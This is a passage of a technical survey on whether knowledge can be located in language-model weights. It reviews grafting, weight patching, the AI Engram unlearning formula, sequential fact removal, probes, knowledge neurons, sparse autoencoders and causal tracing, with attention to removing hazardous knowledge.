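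Grafting comes from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They took a model's weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, and after it, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and combined them:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Where $\gamma$ is one, the grafted model gets the fine-tuned weight, and elsewhere it keeps the old weight. To choose $\gamma$, the researchers began with the weights that fine-tuning had changed most, then adjusted the selection to make the grafted model as good as possible at the task.

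They tried this with RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Grafting 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500 numbers, recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. With the larger training sets, average accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks, and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks that compare two sentences.

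The ICLR post compares the weights in the region Panigrahi and colleagues identified to the synapses that strengthen when an animal learns a motor skill. In the experiment it cites, shrinking the tagged synapses disrupted the skill, but shrinking untagged ones did not. The post also notes that the neuroscientists tagged their synapses during learning, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues computed their region by optimization.

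The grafting study includes some good controls. At small sizes, the chosen regions did much better than both random regions and the weights that had changed most in fine-tuning, so the amount a weight changes is a poor guide to whether the skill depends on it. When the researchers trained one model on eight tasks at once and searched for a region for each, the regions hardly overlapped. Grafting any one region helped mainly with its own task and similar ones.

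These results are still weaker evidence of storage than they look. The search used examples of the task, while the random regions were chosen without them, so some of the gap between the found region and the random ones may come from the search. RoBERTa, which received the graft, already had extensive knowledge of language, and Panigrahi and colleagues note that as few as 32 examples can teach such a model a new task. The graft may have connected abilities the model already had to the answers the task required.

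Whether a skill could be located in a small region also depended on how the researchers trained the model. When they fine-tuned it on a single task with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, they found no small region that worked, although the model was about as good at the task. When they added a penalty for changing weights, they found small regions again. A language model therefore doesn't necessarily hold a skill in a region as small as 8,500 weights, and a developer shouldn't assume that a model trained in the usual way will.

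### Transplanting facts and instructions

Transplanting invented facts is a stricter test than transplanting skills, because the original model can't already know them. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, fine-tuned four models on 1,000 sets of invented details about films and actors. They then ran the original models with fine-tuned weights swapped in for only some of the words in a sentence. Using the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and at the last word before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none.

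These are good tests because together they cover sufficiency and necessity, but they only show at which words the new weights matter, not which weights those are. To identify the weights, Nief and colleagues used the fact that models trained on "A starred with B" often cannot complete "B starred with". They trained one model on both directions and another on only one. The second model learned the form of the task but could not supply the answers in the untrained direction. They then copied parts of the first model into the second at the last word before the answer.

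In Gemma and Llama 3, the MLP layers and attention output weights in the last quarter of the model accounted for most of the recall. The output weights carry what attention has gathered into the running total. The other attention weights made little difference, provided the recipient had learned the form of the task. This suggests that the models stored particular facts mainly in the MLP and output weights, and used the other attention weights for something more general. However, Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five predictions, and recall at the last word was much weaker in two older models.

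Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, give an example of a region that is necessary but not sufficient. They compared Llama models before and after training to follow instructions, looking for the weights that let the model follow one instruction, to answer in capital letters. Interventions on activations pointed to certain attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Disabling a few of these heads badly damaged the behavior, but copying them into the model from before the training restored little of it. Copying a set of neurons from early layers restored much more.

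Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads route the instruction and the early neurons are closer to its source. The heads also attended more to the instruction than randomly chosen heads did, which fits this account. Following an instruction differs from knowing a fact, so the early layers may have no special role in storing facts. But if these researchers had relied on ablation alone, they would have misidentified where the behavior came from, and the same mistake could happen with hazardous knowledge.

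### The AI Engram method

*AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns the engram criteria into equations. Its method gives a formula for the part of a model's weights that holds a chosen concept, such as a category of images or a set of facts.

Consider one layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. The weights are $W_0$ before training and $W_1$ afterward, so the layer learned $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$. The researchers run target examples, which involve the concept, and reference examples, which do not, through the trained model. They call the inputs that reach the layer $X^+$ for the target examples and $X^-$ for the reference examples. They want to find $W^+$, the share of the weights that belongs to the concept, and they impose four constraints:

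- Sufficiency: adding $W^+$ to the untrained layer should make it respond to the target as the trained layer does, so $(W_0 + W^+)X^+ \approx W_1X^+$.
- Necessity: subtracting $W^+$ from the trained layer should return its response to the untrained state, so $(W_1 - W^+)X^+ \approx W_0X^+$.
- Specificity: neither change should affect the layer's response to reference inputs, so $W^+X^- \approx 0$.
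- Reactivation: $W^+$ should reproduce the layer's internal response to the concept, and not only the model's final answer. The equations for sufficiency and necessity already require this, because they compare what the layer computes.

Adding up the squared errors gives the objective, the quantity that $W^+$ should make as small as possible:

$$L(W^+) = 2\,\lVert (W^+ - \Delta W)X^+ \rVert^2 + 2\,\lVert W^+X^- \rVert^2$$

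The first term is small when $W^+$ accounts for what the layer learned about the target, and the second is small when $W^+$ has little effect on reference inputs. The first term covers both sufficiency and necessity, because rearranging either of their equations gives $W^+X^+ \approx \Delta W X^+$. Combining them is correct for a single linear layer, but in a whole model a component can meet one criterion without meeting the other, as the attention heads did in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

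The solution is

$$W^+ = \Delta W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^\dagger$$

where $\Sigma^+ = X^+(X^+)^\top$ and $\Sigma^- = X^-(X^-)^\top$. These matrices summarize which combinations of input numbers, or directions, the two sets of examples use and how heavily they use them. The symbol $\dagger$ stands for the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse of a matrix when it has one. Roughly speaking, the formula looks at how much of the total use of each direction comes from target examples, and assigns that share of the weights to the concept.

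Kwon and colleagues then make one more simplification. They treat the layer's starting weights as zero, on the grounds that random starting weights contain nothing useful, and replace $\Delta W$ with the layer's full weights:

$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^\dagger$$

The method removes the concept by subtracting $\alpha W^+$ from the weights of each layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. It needs only one pass through the examples and no further training.

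A small case shows what the formula does. Take a layer with two input numbers, one output and weights $W = [2, 1]$. Three of the four target inputs are $(1, 0)$ and one is $(0, 1)$. For the reference inputs it is the other way around: one is $(1, 0)$ and three are $(0, 1)$. Then $\Sigma^+$ has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $\Sigma^-$ has 1 and 3, and their sum has 4 and 4. The target accounts for three-quarters of the use of the first direction and one-quarter of the second, so

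$$W^+ = [2 \times \tfrac{3}{4},\; 1 \times \tfrac{1}{4}] = [1.5,\; 0.25]$$

Subtracting this leaves $[0.5, 0.75]$. The layer's response to the typical target input, $(1, 0)$, falls from 2 to 0.5, and its response to the typical reference input, $(0, 1)$, falls from 1 to 0.75. The one reference input that looks like a typical target loses three-quarters of its response. Removing the concept therefore also weakens the layer's response to reference inputs, and does not fully remove its response to the target.

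This happens because the formula is a compromise between the two terms of the objective. Kwon and colleagues derive it by requiring $W^+X^-$ to be exactly zero, but acknowledge that the result acts as a soft filter. In the small case, the strict requirement would leave only $W^+ = [0, 0]$, because the reference inputs use both directions. The same would happen in a language model if the reference texts were varied enough to use every direction.

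### Results on images and invented authors

Kwon and colleagues first removed categories from image classifiers. They compared each edited model with one retrained without the category, using a score that equals 1 when the two are equally accurate on the removed category, on the remaining categories and on test images. In a classifier with ten categories, their method scored 0.984 and the best of six alternatives scored 0.956. In one with 100 categories, their method scored 0.983, about the same as the best alternative's 0.980.

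The removals were also quite specific. In a classifier with 100 categories, removing one category lowered accuracy on related categories by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Oak trees, for example, were a related category when the target was maple trees. Accuracy on unrelated categories hardly fell.

The results for the models' activations were less clear. At the edit strength Kwon and colleagues chose for the ten-category classifier, the removed category was still easier to tell apart from the others than in the retrained model, with a separability of 0.611 compared with 0.410. A stronger edit reduced separability to 0.379, close to the retrained model's value, but also lowered the main score to 0.930.

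For a language model, they used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on all 200 and then made it unlearn 20. They measured exact memorization on a scale where 0 means the model reproduces the original answers no more closely than a model that never saw those 20 authors, and 1 means it reproduces them as closely as before unlearning. Their method reached 0.028, while the best rival reached about 0.095. It took about two minutes, compared with tens of minutes to an hour for methods that retrain the model.

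The method did much worse on privacy, scoring 0.645 against 0.955 for the best rival, AltPO. This score is 1 when an attacker cannot distinguish the model's probabilities for the forget set from those of a model that never trained on it. The model no longer recited the answers, but its probabilities still differed from those of a model that had never read them. This doesn't necessarily mean that facts survived, because suppressing the forget set too strongly would also lower the score.

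To see where the trace was, Kwon and colleagues divided the size of $W^+$ by the size of $W$ for each type of weight. The ratio was highest for the query and key weights in attention and the gate weights in the MLP layers. Query and key weights determine which earlier words attention draws on, and gate weights help determine which neurons in an MLP layer become active.

Removing the trace from only the query, key and gate weights gave an overall score of 0.819, the same as removing it from all types of weight. Removing it from all the other types gave only 0.238, and exact memorization stayed at 0.505. Removing it from the query and key weights but not the gate weights gave 0.510. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the query, key and gate weights are "precisely where the target memory resides".

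### Does the method find where knowledge is stored?

Kwon and colleagues built the formula to satisfy the engram criteria as well as possible, so its output roughly satisfying them is not evidence that a model contains engrams. The formula gives an answer for any weights, including ones that no training produced. In the small case, for example, weights of $[5, -7]$ would give a $W^+$ of $[3.75, -1.75]$. A model that had never seen the 20 authors would therefore have a "trace" of them too. An obvious control is to compute the trace in such a model and see how much it differs from the trace in a model that has seen them.

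The formula also doesn't depend on neuroscience. Kwon and colleagues show in an appendix that it differs from UCE, an older method for editing concepts in image generators, only in how it stabilizes the inverse. Their version has an overall score of 0.818 on TOFU, compared with 0.659 for UCE. That is a good reason to prefer it as an unlearning method, but it doesn't show whether the weights it changes are a memory.

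The removal experiments are evidence of necessity, because they could have failed. Kwon and colleagues define sufficiency as giving a concept to a naive model by adding the trace, but they report no such transplant, even in the appendices. Their closest experiment used a model that reconstructs pictures of faces and already had the concept of eyeglasses. Subtracting the trace for eyeglasses made the glasses fade, and adding it made them more prominent.

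They also report no results for matched random regions. Comparing types of weight is a poor substitute, because the successful version of the method edits each matrix in proportion to the ratio between $W^+$ and $W$, so it edits the query, key and gate weights most strongly. Editing only the other weights may have failed partly because those edits were weaker. A fairer test would change both groups by the same amount.

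Another reason to be cautious about the concentration in query and key weights is that it may come from the model's original training. In each layer of Llama, the query, key and value weights all receive the same input, so $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the same for all three. (Value weights determine what information attention takes from the words it draws on.) If the ratio is higher for query weights than for value weights, the difference must come from the weight matrices themselves, which were mostly formed before the model was fine-tuned on the invented authors. Repeating the calculation on the model before fine-tuning, or with an unrelated forget set, would show whether the pattern has anything to do with those authors.

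Even if the pattern is specific to the authors, these weights may serve retrieval. Query and key weights select which words to draw on, and gate weights select which neurons to use. Damaging them could stop a model from retrieving facts stored in other weights, much as disabling an entity cell does. Nief and colleagues' transplants are consistent with this for attention, since the output weights and the MLP layers supplied newly learned facts. Gate weights are part of the MLP layers, so the two studies' findings about them may agree.

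TOFU also allows a more direct check, because the model learned about the authors only during fine-tuning. Whatever it stored about them must be in the difference between its weights before and after. When Kwon and colleagues used this difference in their formula in place of the full weights, exact memorization rose from 0.028 to 0.617, and the overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446. They explain that editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so errors build up through the model, and that correcting for this would require a slow layer-by-layer calculation.

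This explanation is plausible, but the version that worked has a different aim. Once the starting weights are set to zero, complete removal means that a layer does not respond to the target inputs at all. A model that never learned about an invented author would still respond to the author's name and to the other words in a question. The successful version may therefore suppress the processing of text like the forget set, much as ZIP suppressed the activity of neurons. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge part of this, describing the trace as a functional component of the finished model that mixes knowledge from its original training and from fine-tuning. Their results support a causal claim about behavior, but they don't show that deleting $W^+$ would delete the knowledge.

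### Removing several facts in turn

*AI Engram* compares each trace, in its plain-language summary, to "an independent building block" that researchers can add or subtract. It goes further in an appendix and proposes that a model should reach the same state whatever order it learns things in. If the traces were separate, the order in which a developer removed them shouldn't matter either.

In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) tested this in July 2026 on three small models, using Kwon and colleagues' published code. The six facts tested included the locations of the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and the Colosseum, the organ that makes insulin, and the creator of the programming language Python. Schessl removed three of the facts using two methods. The first computed all the traces from the original model and subtracted them, while the second recomputed the next trace after each removal.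 The final weights from the two methods differed by 61% to 71% of the size of the whole edit.

The order of removal also mattered. Removing knowledge of the Eiffel Tower and then the Louvre, rather than the reverse, changed the resulting model by 81% to 100% of the size of the edit. For the Eiffel Tower and Python, which have little in common, the difference was still 47% to 68%. In one model, Qwen3-0.6B, the order of the two Paris landmarks determined whether the model retained the Colosseum's location. The correct answer had an average probability of about 43% per token in one order and about 0.15% in the other.

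Some interference is expected, because when two traces overlap, removing one changes the weights that the formula uses to compute the other. But the size of the effect is hard to reconcile with the traces being independent building blocks. The difference between the two pairs also suggests that related facts share more of their traces, which would make it harder to separate dangerous virology from the rest of biology.

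Schessl claims that removing other facts can partly restore one that was already removed. In Qwen2-0.5B, removing a fact about the Eiffel Tower reduced the probability of the correct answer from about 95% per token to about 0.01%. After two unrelated removals, it rose to about 0.8%, a large relative increase that still left the correct answer very unlikely.

The increase in Qwen3-0.6B is even less convincing as a sign of returning knowledge. Before the increase, the model gave the correct answer a lower probability than random choice from its vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would have. Later edits may only have weakened that suppression. The third model, TinyLlama, had little knowledge of the fact to begin with. Schessl also did not run the planned recovery test, which would have briefly retrained the models after each removal.

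The experiment was limited in other ways. Schessl computed each trace from four sentences about the fact and used only ten neutral sentences as reference, so the formula had little data on what to protect. A larger reference set, such as the thousands of questions in TOFU, might reduce the interference. All the edits also used a single strength, 0.6, and weaker edits might combine better. Schessl does not dispute Kwon and colleagues' results for single edits, but a developer who removes hazardous subjects one at a time would need to retest every earlier removal after each new one.

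## What probes and attribution scores can show

Ablation and transplant test a region that researchers have already chosen. To choose it, they usually start with a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations, or with attribution scores, which rank neurons by how much they contribute to an answer. Both are quick to compute but tend to find something whether or not the knowledge is there.

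### What a probe reads

A researcher trains a probe to predict a labeled property of many inputs from one layer's activations. If the probe can predict the labels of new inputs, the activations contain information about the property. But the probe itself may do much of the computation needed to predict the labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorize labels. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8%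 on the random ones. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the neural network and 26.0 for the linear probe.

The layer that appears to encode a property can depend on whether probes are judged by accuracy or selectivity. In ELMo, linear probes for grammar were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorize.

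Even a selective probe can read information that has little to do with the model's answers. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions in the activations that carried this information did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

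Further interventions suggested that the same directions help determine where the models attend, so the models did not appear to ignore depth entirely. These models had only two layers, but larger models show a similar gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that in Qwen3 14B, a probe could often read which broader category a concept belonged to, but the directions the paper identified had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

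### Integrated gradients

Attribution scores are closer to the model's behavior, because they start from its answer. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how fast the probability of the answer changes as a neuron's activation changes slightly. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used a more careful version called integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

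Here $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's activation when the model processes the question, and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer at a given activation. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation goes from zero to $\bar{w}_i$, and the integral adds up the gradients along the way. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on the question "What is the capital of Ireland?", and the probability of "Dublin" depends on its activation $w$ as follows:

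$$P(w) = 0.1 + 0.8w - 0.4w^2$$

The gradient is $0.8 - 0.8w$, which is zero at the neuron's actual activation. Judged by that alone, the neuron would seem irrelevant. Integrating gives

$$1 \times \int_0^1 (0.8 - 0.8\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.4$$

and the 20-step approximation gives 0.38. Turning the neuron off would lower the probability of "Dublin" from 0.5 to 0.1, which is also a drop of 0.4. The two numbers always agree when only one neuron varies, because integrating a gradient recovers the total change.

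The formula therefore estimates how ablating one neuron would change one answer. This is more than a correlation, but as with ablation, a neuron that helps retrieve a fact can score as highly as one that stores it.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a small model that fills in missing words. BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. They used 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's birthplace, with an average of almost nine wordings per relation.

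In "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers", Dai et al. kept, for each wording of a fact, the neurons with attribution scores above 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that more than 70% of the wordings had in common, assuming that wordings of one fact share the neurons that express it but not those that handle grammar or vocabulary. Finally, they adjusted the 70% cutoff for each relation until its facts had between two and five neurons on average, and called the remaining neurons knowledge neurons. The average was 4.13 per fact, but this doesn't show that BERT keeps a fact in about four neurons, because the procedure was set up to return about that many and could do so even for a fact that involves hundreds.

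Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. For comparison, the researchers also selected neurons by how active they were, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Setting those neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling them also lowered it slightly. So a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its effect. But only the knowledge neurons were selected for their effect on the answer, which accounts for at least some of the gap.

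A better test used sentences from the web that had not been used to find the neurons. When a sentence mentioned, for example, both Ireland and Dublin, and the researchers blanked out "Dublin", the fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485. When a sentence mentioned only Ireland and the blank was a random word, the average was 0.019. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded most to sentences that called Dublin the capital, and hardly at all to one that called it an iconic destination. This is some evidence that the neurons respond to the fact. However, most knowledge neurons were in BERT's last few layers, and a neuron that only pushes the output toward "Dublin" would also be most active where "Dublin" is the obvious word for the blank.

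Dai and colleagues also edited the weights, replacing the old answer with a new one in the values of about four knowledge neurons. The new answer became BERT's top prediction 34.4% of the time. The same edit to random neurons never worked, but this is a weak control because an inactive neuron adds nothing to the output, whatever its value contains. Random neurons that were equally active on the question would have been a fairer comparison.

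"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also tests erasure, which is closer to what a developer would want to do with hazardous knowledge. It sets 20 neurons to zero to remove a whole relation, such as people's birthplaces. Removing birthplaces raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 107% for that relation and by only 1% for others. Removing places of work raised it by 141% for that relation and by 10% for others. These removals were fairly specific, but higher perplexity shows only that the model became worse at giving the answers.

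### Neurons for grammar

If the procedure finds where facts are stored, its results should depend on whether it is searching for a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used it to search for grammar instead. They ran it on BERT with sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "those horses".

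The search found two neurons. One appeared for every pair of a noun with "these" or "those", and the other for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". Neither appeared for pairs of the opposite grammatical number. On the measures Niu and colleagues used, grammar was about as localized as facts, and the neurons for both were in the same upper layers.

Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words not used to find it, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before a plural noun but doesn't require one ("scattered rioting" is correct). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and that MLP neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

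These changes in probability rarely changed the model's choice. BERT chose the correct form in every sentence in the main test before the intervention, and in 94.8% of them afterward. The intervention changed even fewer choices in the other tests that Niu and colleagues report. They also cite results for facts in two larger models, where editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

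The 29% drop in probability that Dai and colleagues measured would often leave a model's answer unchanged. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 60% would still give it about 43% after such a drop, and it would usually remain the top answer. A user asking for a step in making a pathogen more transmissible would then get the same answer as before.

A search that always returns a handful of neurons cannot show that knowledge is concentrated in a handful of neurons. The neurons it returned also made too little difference to the model's final choice to hold most of the information. Finding neurons for grammar is still compatible with facts having locations, since a model has to store grammar somewhere too. It is also unclear whether patterns of word use are sharply distinct from knowledge in a system that learned both by predicting words.

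### One fact, several wordings

Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact share neurons. *Knowledge Localization* tested this in GPT-2 and two Llama models. For each fact, the researchers found the neurons for every wording separately, then computed the share that appeared for more than one wording. They counted a fact as inconsistent if this share fell below a chosen threshold. In LLaMA3-8b, the newest of the three models, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three methods of finding neurons. On average, only about 3% of the neurons found for an inconsistent fact appeared for more than one wording.

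The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it does not favor the critics' case, because even among the facts that counted as consistent, the average share was below 20%. A more serious objection is that all three search methods are versions of integrated gradients, so they could have the same flaw. If the scores are noisy, two wordings could produce different lists of neurons even though the model uses the same neurons for both.

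An erasure test makes noise a less likely explanation. The researchers zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one wording of a question, then asked the question in other wordings. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on the original wording and 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but the score for preserving unrelated facts fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity on ordinary text more than doubled.

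*Knowledge Localization* concludes that such neurons are tied to the question rather than the fact, and that attention determines which of them are used. When the researchers suppressed the strongest attention scores, the neurons for that question became less active, while other neurons changed little. This fits with Elhelo and colleagues' finding that different components support the same fact in different formats.

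Some of the neurons a search finds may only help retrieve knowledge, as Yona and colleagues' entity cells appear to. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (Dinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies attention neurons that respond to keywords, such as the characters and places in books that a model can recite. Dinh and colleagues tested the keywords by stopping selected attention heads from attending to them, and used an equal number of random words as a control. This is a sensible way to find retrieval cues, but it only weakly supports their suggestion that the neurons may be a location for memory.

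### Superposition

Neurons may be the wrong unit to search. Models appear to represent many more concepts than they have neurons in a layer, an idea known as superposition. Each concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a particular pattern across many neurons. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, the activations $x$ are a weighted sum of feature directions $f_j$:

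$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

There are many more features ($m$) than numbers in $x$, but nearly all the strengths $a_j$ are zero on any input, so the features seldom interfere with each other.

For example, two neurons can represent three subjects. Let France be the pattern $(1, 0)$, smallpox $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and chess $(-0.5, -0.87)$. When text about smallpox activates the smallpox pattern with a strength of 2, the activations are $(-1, 1.73)$. Both neurons help represent both smallpox and chess, so neither is specific to smallpox. Disabling the second neuron leaves $(-1, 0)$, which is the sum of the smallpox and chess patterns, each with a strength of 1. The ablation has halved the smallpox signal and created a chess signal.

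A description using features would be much simpler: 2 for smallpox and 0 for everything else. Knowledge that looks scattered across neurons can therefore be described with few features, given the right dictionary. A failed search for knowledge neurons does not show that the knowledge is spread throughout the model. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues for this reason that features are better than neurons for analyzing what a model knows.

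### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Nobody knows a real model's features in advance, so researchers try to learn them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate small network that turns activations into a long list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations as $\hat{x}$ from a learned dictionary of directions. Its training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

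The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, and penalizing it keeps most of them at zero.

An SAE can score well on these measures even if its dictionary doesn't contain the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by inventing 3,200 features, combining them into artificial activations of 100 numbers each, and training four kinds of SAE on the result. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, the SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Knowledge of how to enhance a pathogen comes up rarely in ordinary text, so the features for it may be among those an SAE is most likely to miss.

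For real models, where the true features are unknown, they built SAEs that could learn only a little. In the version that did best, each direction in the dictionary began at random and had to stay close to where it began. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, it nearly matched fully trained SAEs:

| Benchmark | Trained SAE | Constrained random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: can a language model describe what activates a feature? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
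| Sparse probing: can a single feature identify a concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: does changing features alter one attribute of an entity and spare the rest? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Keeping directions "close" to their starting points still leaves some room for learning. The rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so a direction could still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with one learned in training, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Baselines with completely fixed random parts did worse on some benchmarks. For example, the causal editing score was 0.57 to 0.62 with a fixed dictionary. The comparison therefore doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the benchmarks rather than of SAEs.

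Chance matches are a serious problem for anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to locate knowledge. The dictionaries for Gemma had 73,728 entries, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some entries in a list that long will match almost any concept by chance. A feature that responds to text about smallpox is therefore weak evidence unless it matches the concept better than the best entry in a random dictionary of the same size.

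*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), another audit of SAE benchmarks, found particular problems with targeted probe perturbation, a test that resembles a localization claim. The test removes the features most closely linked to one concept, then checks whether this degrades a probe for that concept more than probes for related ones. When the test removed 500 features, scores got worse as the SAEs trained for longer. When it removed 50, repeated scores for the same SAE typically varied by about 23% of the average. The most reliable benchmark was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of 5.

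Even a perfect smallpox feature would be a direction in the activations. Many weights in earlier layers may help produce that direction, so finding it would not show which of those weights hold the knowledge.

Features can be more informative when researchers combine them with interventions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to break down a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from Gemma-2-9B's activations. Of the 100 features that best matched the probe's direction, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features found only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested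 them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for those only on the probe's list. Even so, most of the features that best matched the probe were not the ones the model's answer depended on most.

### Turning a readout into evidence

A developer might report that a probe on layer 12 can distinguish true statements about smallpox from false ones. The developer needs to test the probe on paraphrases, including other question formats, that were not used to choose the layer or train the probe. The developer should also hold out whole facts, since a probe can memorize that a particular statement is true however it is worded. The equivalent test for neurons is to search for them with one set of wordings and measure the effect on another. Most facts in *Knowledge Localization* failed this test.

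A control task checks what the probe could have learned without the knowledge. The basic version uses random labels, but a well-designed control also rules out specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls. The developer could likewise shuffle the true and false labels among statements about the same aspect of smallpox, to test whether the probe detects more than the topic.

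Control tasks can mislead because they assume that success on random labels comes from the probe and not from the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads information by adding a trained prompt to the model's input. The method scored 74% on random word labels, which by that measure made it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Even a probe that does little itself can learn random labels easily if the activation clearly identifies each word.

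The developer also needs to compare layer 12 with the rest of the network. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, although interventions had their largest effect at a single early layer. A researcher who had tested only layer 12 would have found perfect accuracy and could have wrongly concluded that the information was located there.

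If layer 5 adds information about smallpox to the model's running total, probes may be able to read it at layer 12 and at every layer after that. A successful probe at layer 12 therefore doesn't show that layer 12 supplied the information. It is more informative to probe what each layer adds and check whether the information was already in that layer's input. The developer should also disable the suspected region and train a new probe on what remains. If the new probe reads the answers just as well, the region was not the only place that held them.

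## Whether editing a location shows that the knowledge is there

A researcher can edit a location instead of reading from it, and Hase and Bansal point out that many studies have checked their locations this way. But a successful edit doesn't show that the knowledge was there, because edits often work just as well in places where nobody thinks the knowledge is. If a developer edits layer 12 and the model gives a new answer about smallpox while its other answers stay the same, the old answer may still have been held elsewhere.

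### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known argument that editing a location shows the knowledge is there. They used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact, and the editing method ROME to change the fact there.

Tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt. In Hase and Bansal's example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, should complete it with "Seattle".

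1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model can hardly tell what the sentence is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the saved activations at one word and one layer.

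If the probability recovers, the restored activations carried enough information to bring back the answer. Repeating the third run for every word and layer produces a map of where this works. Since a single MLP layer adds little to the running total, researchers usually restore several neighboring layers at once, ten in the case of the Space Needle. They often express the result as the fraction of the lost probability that returns:

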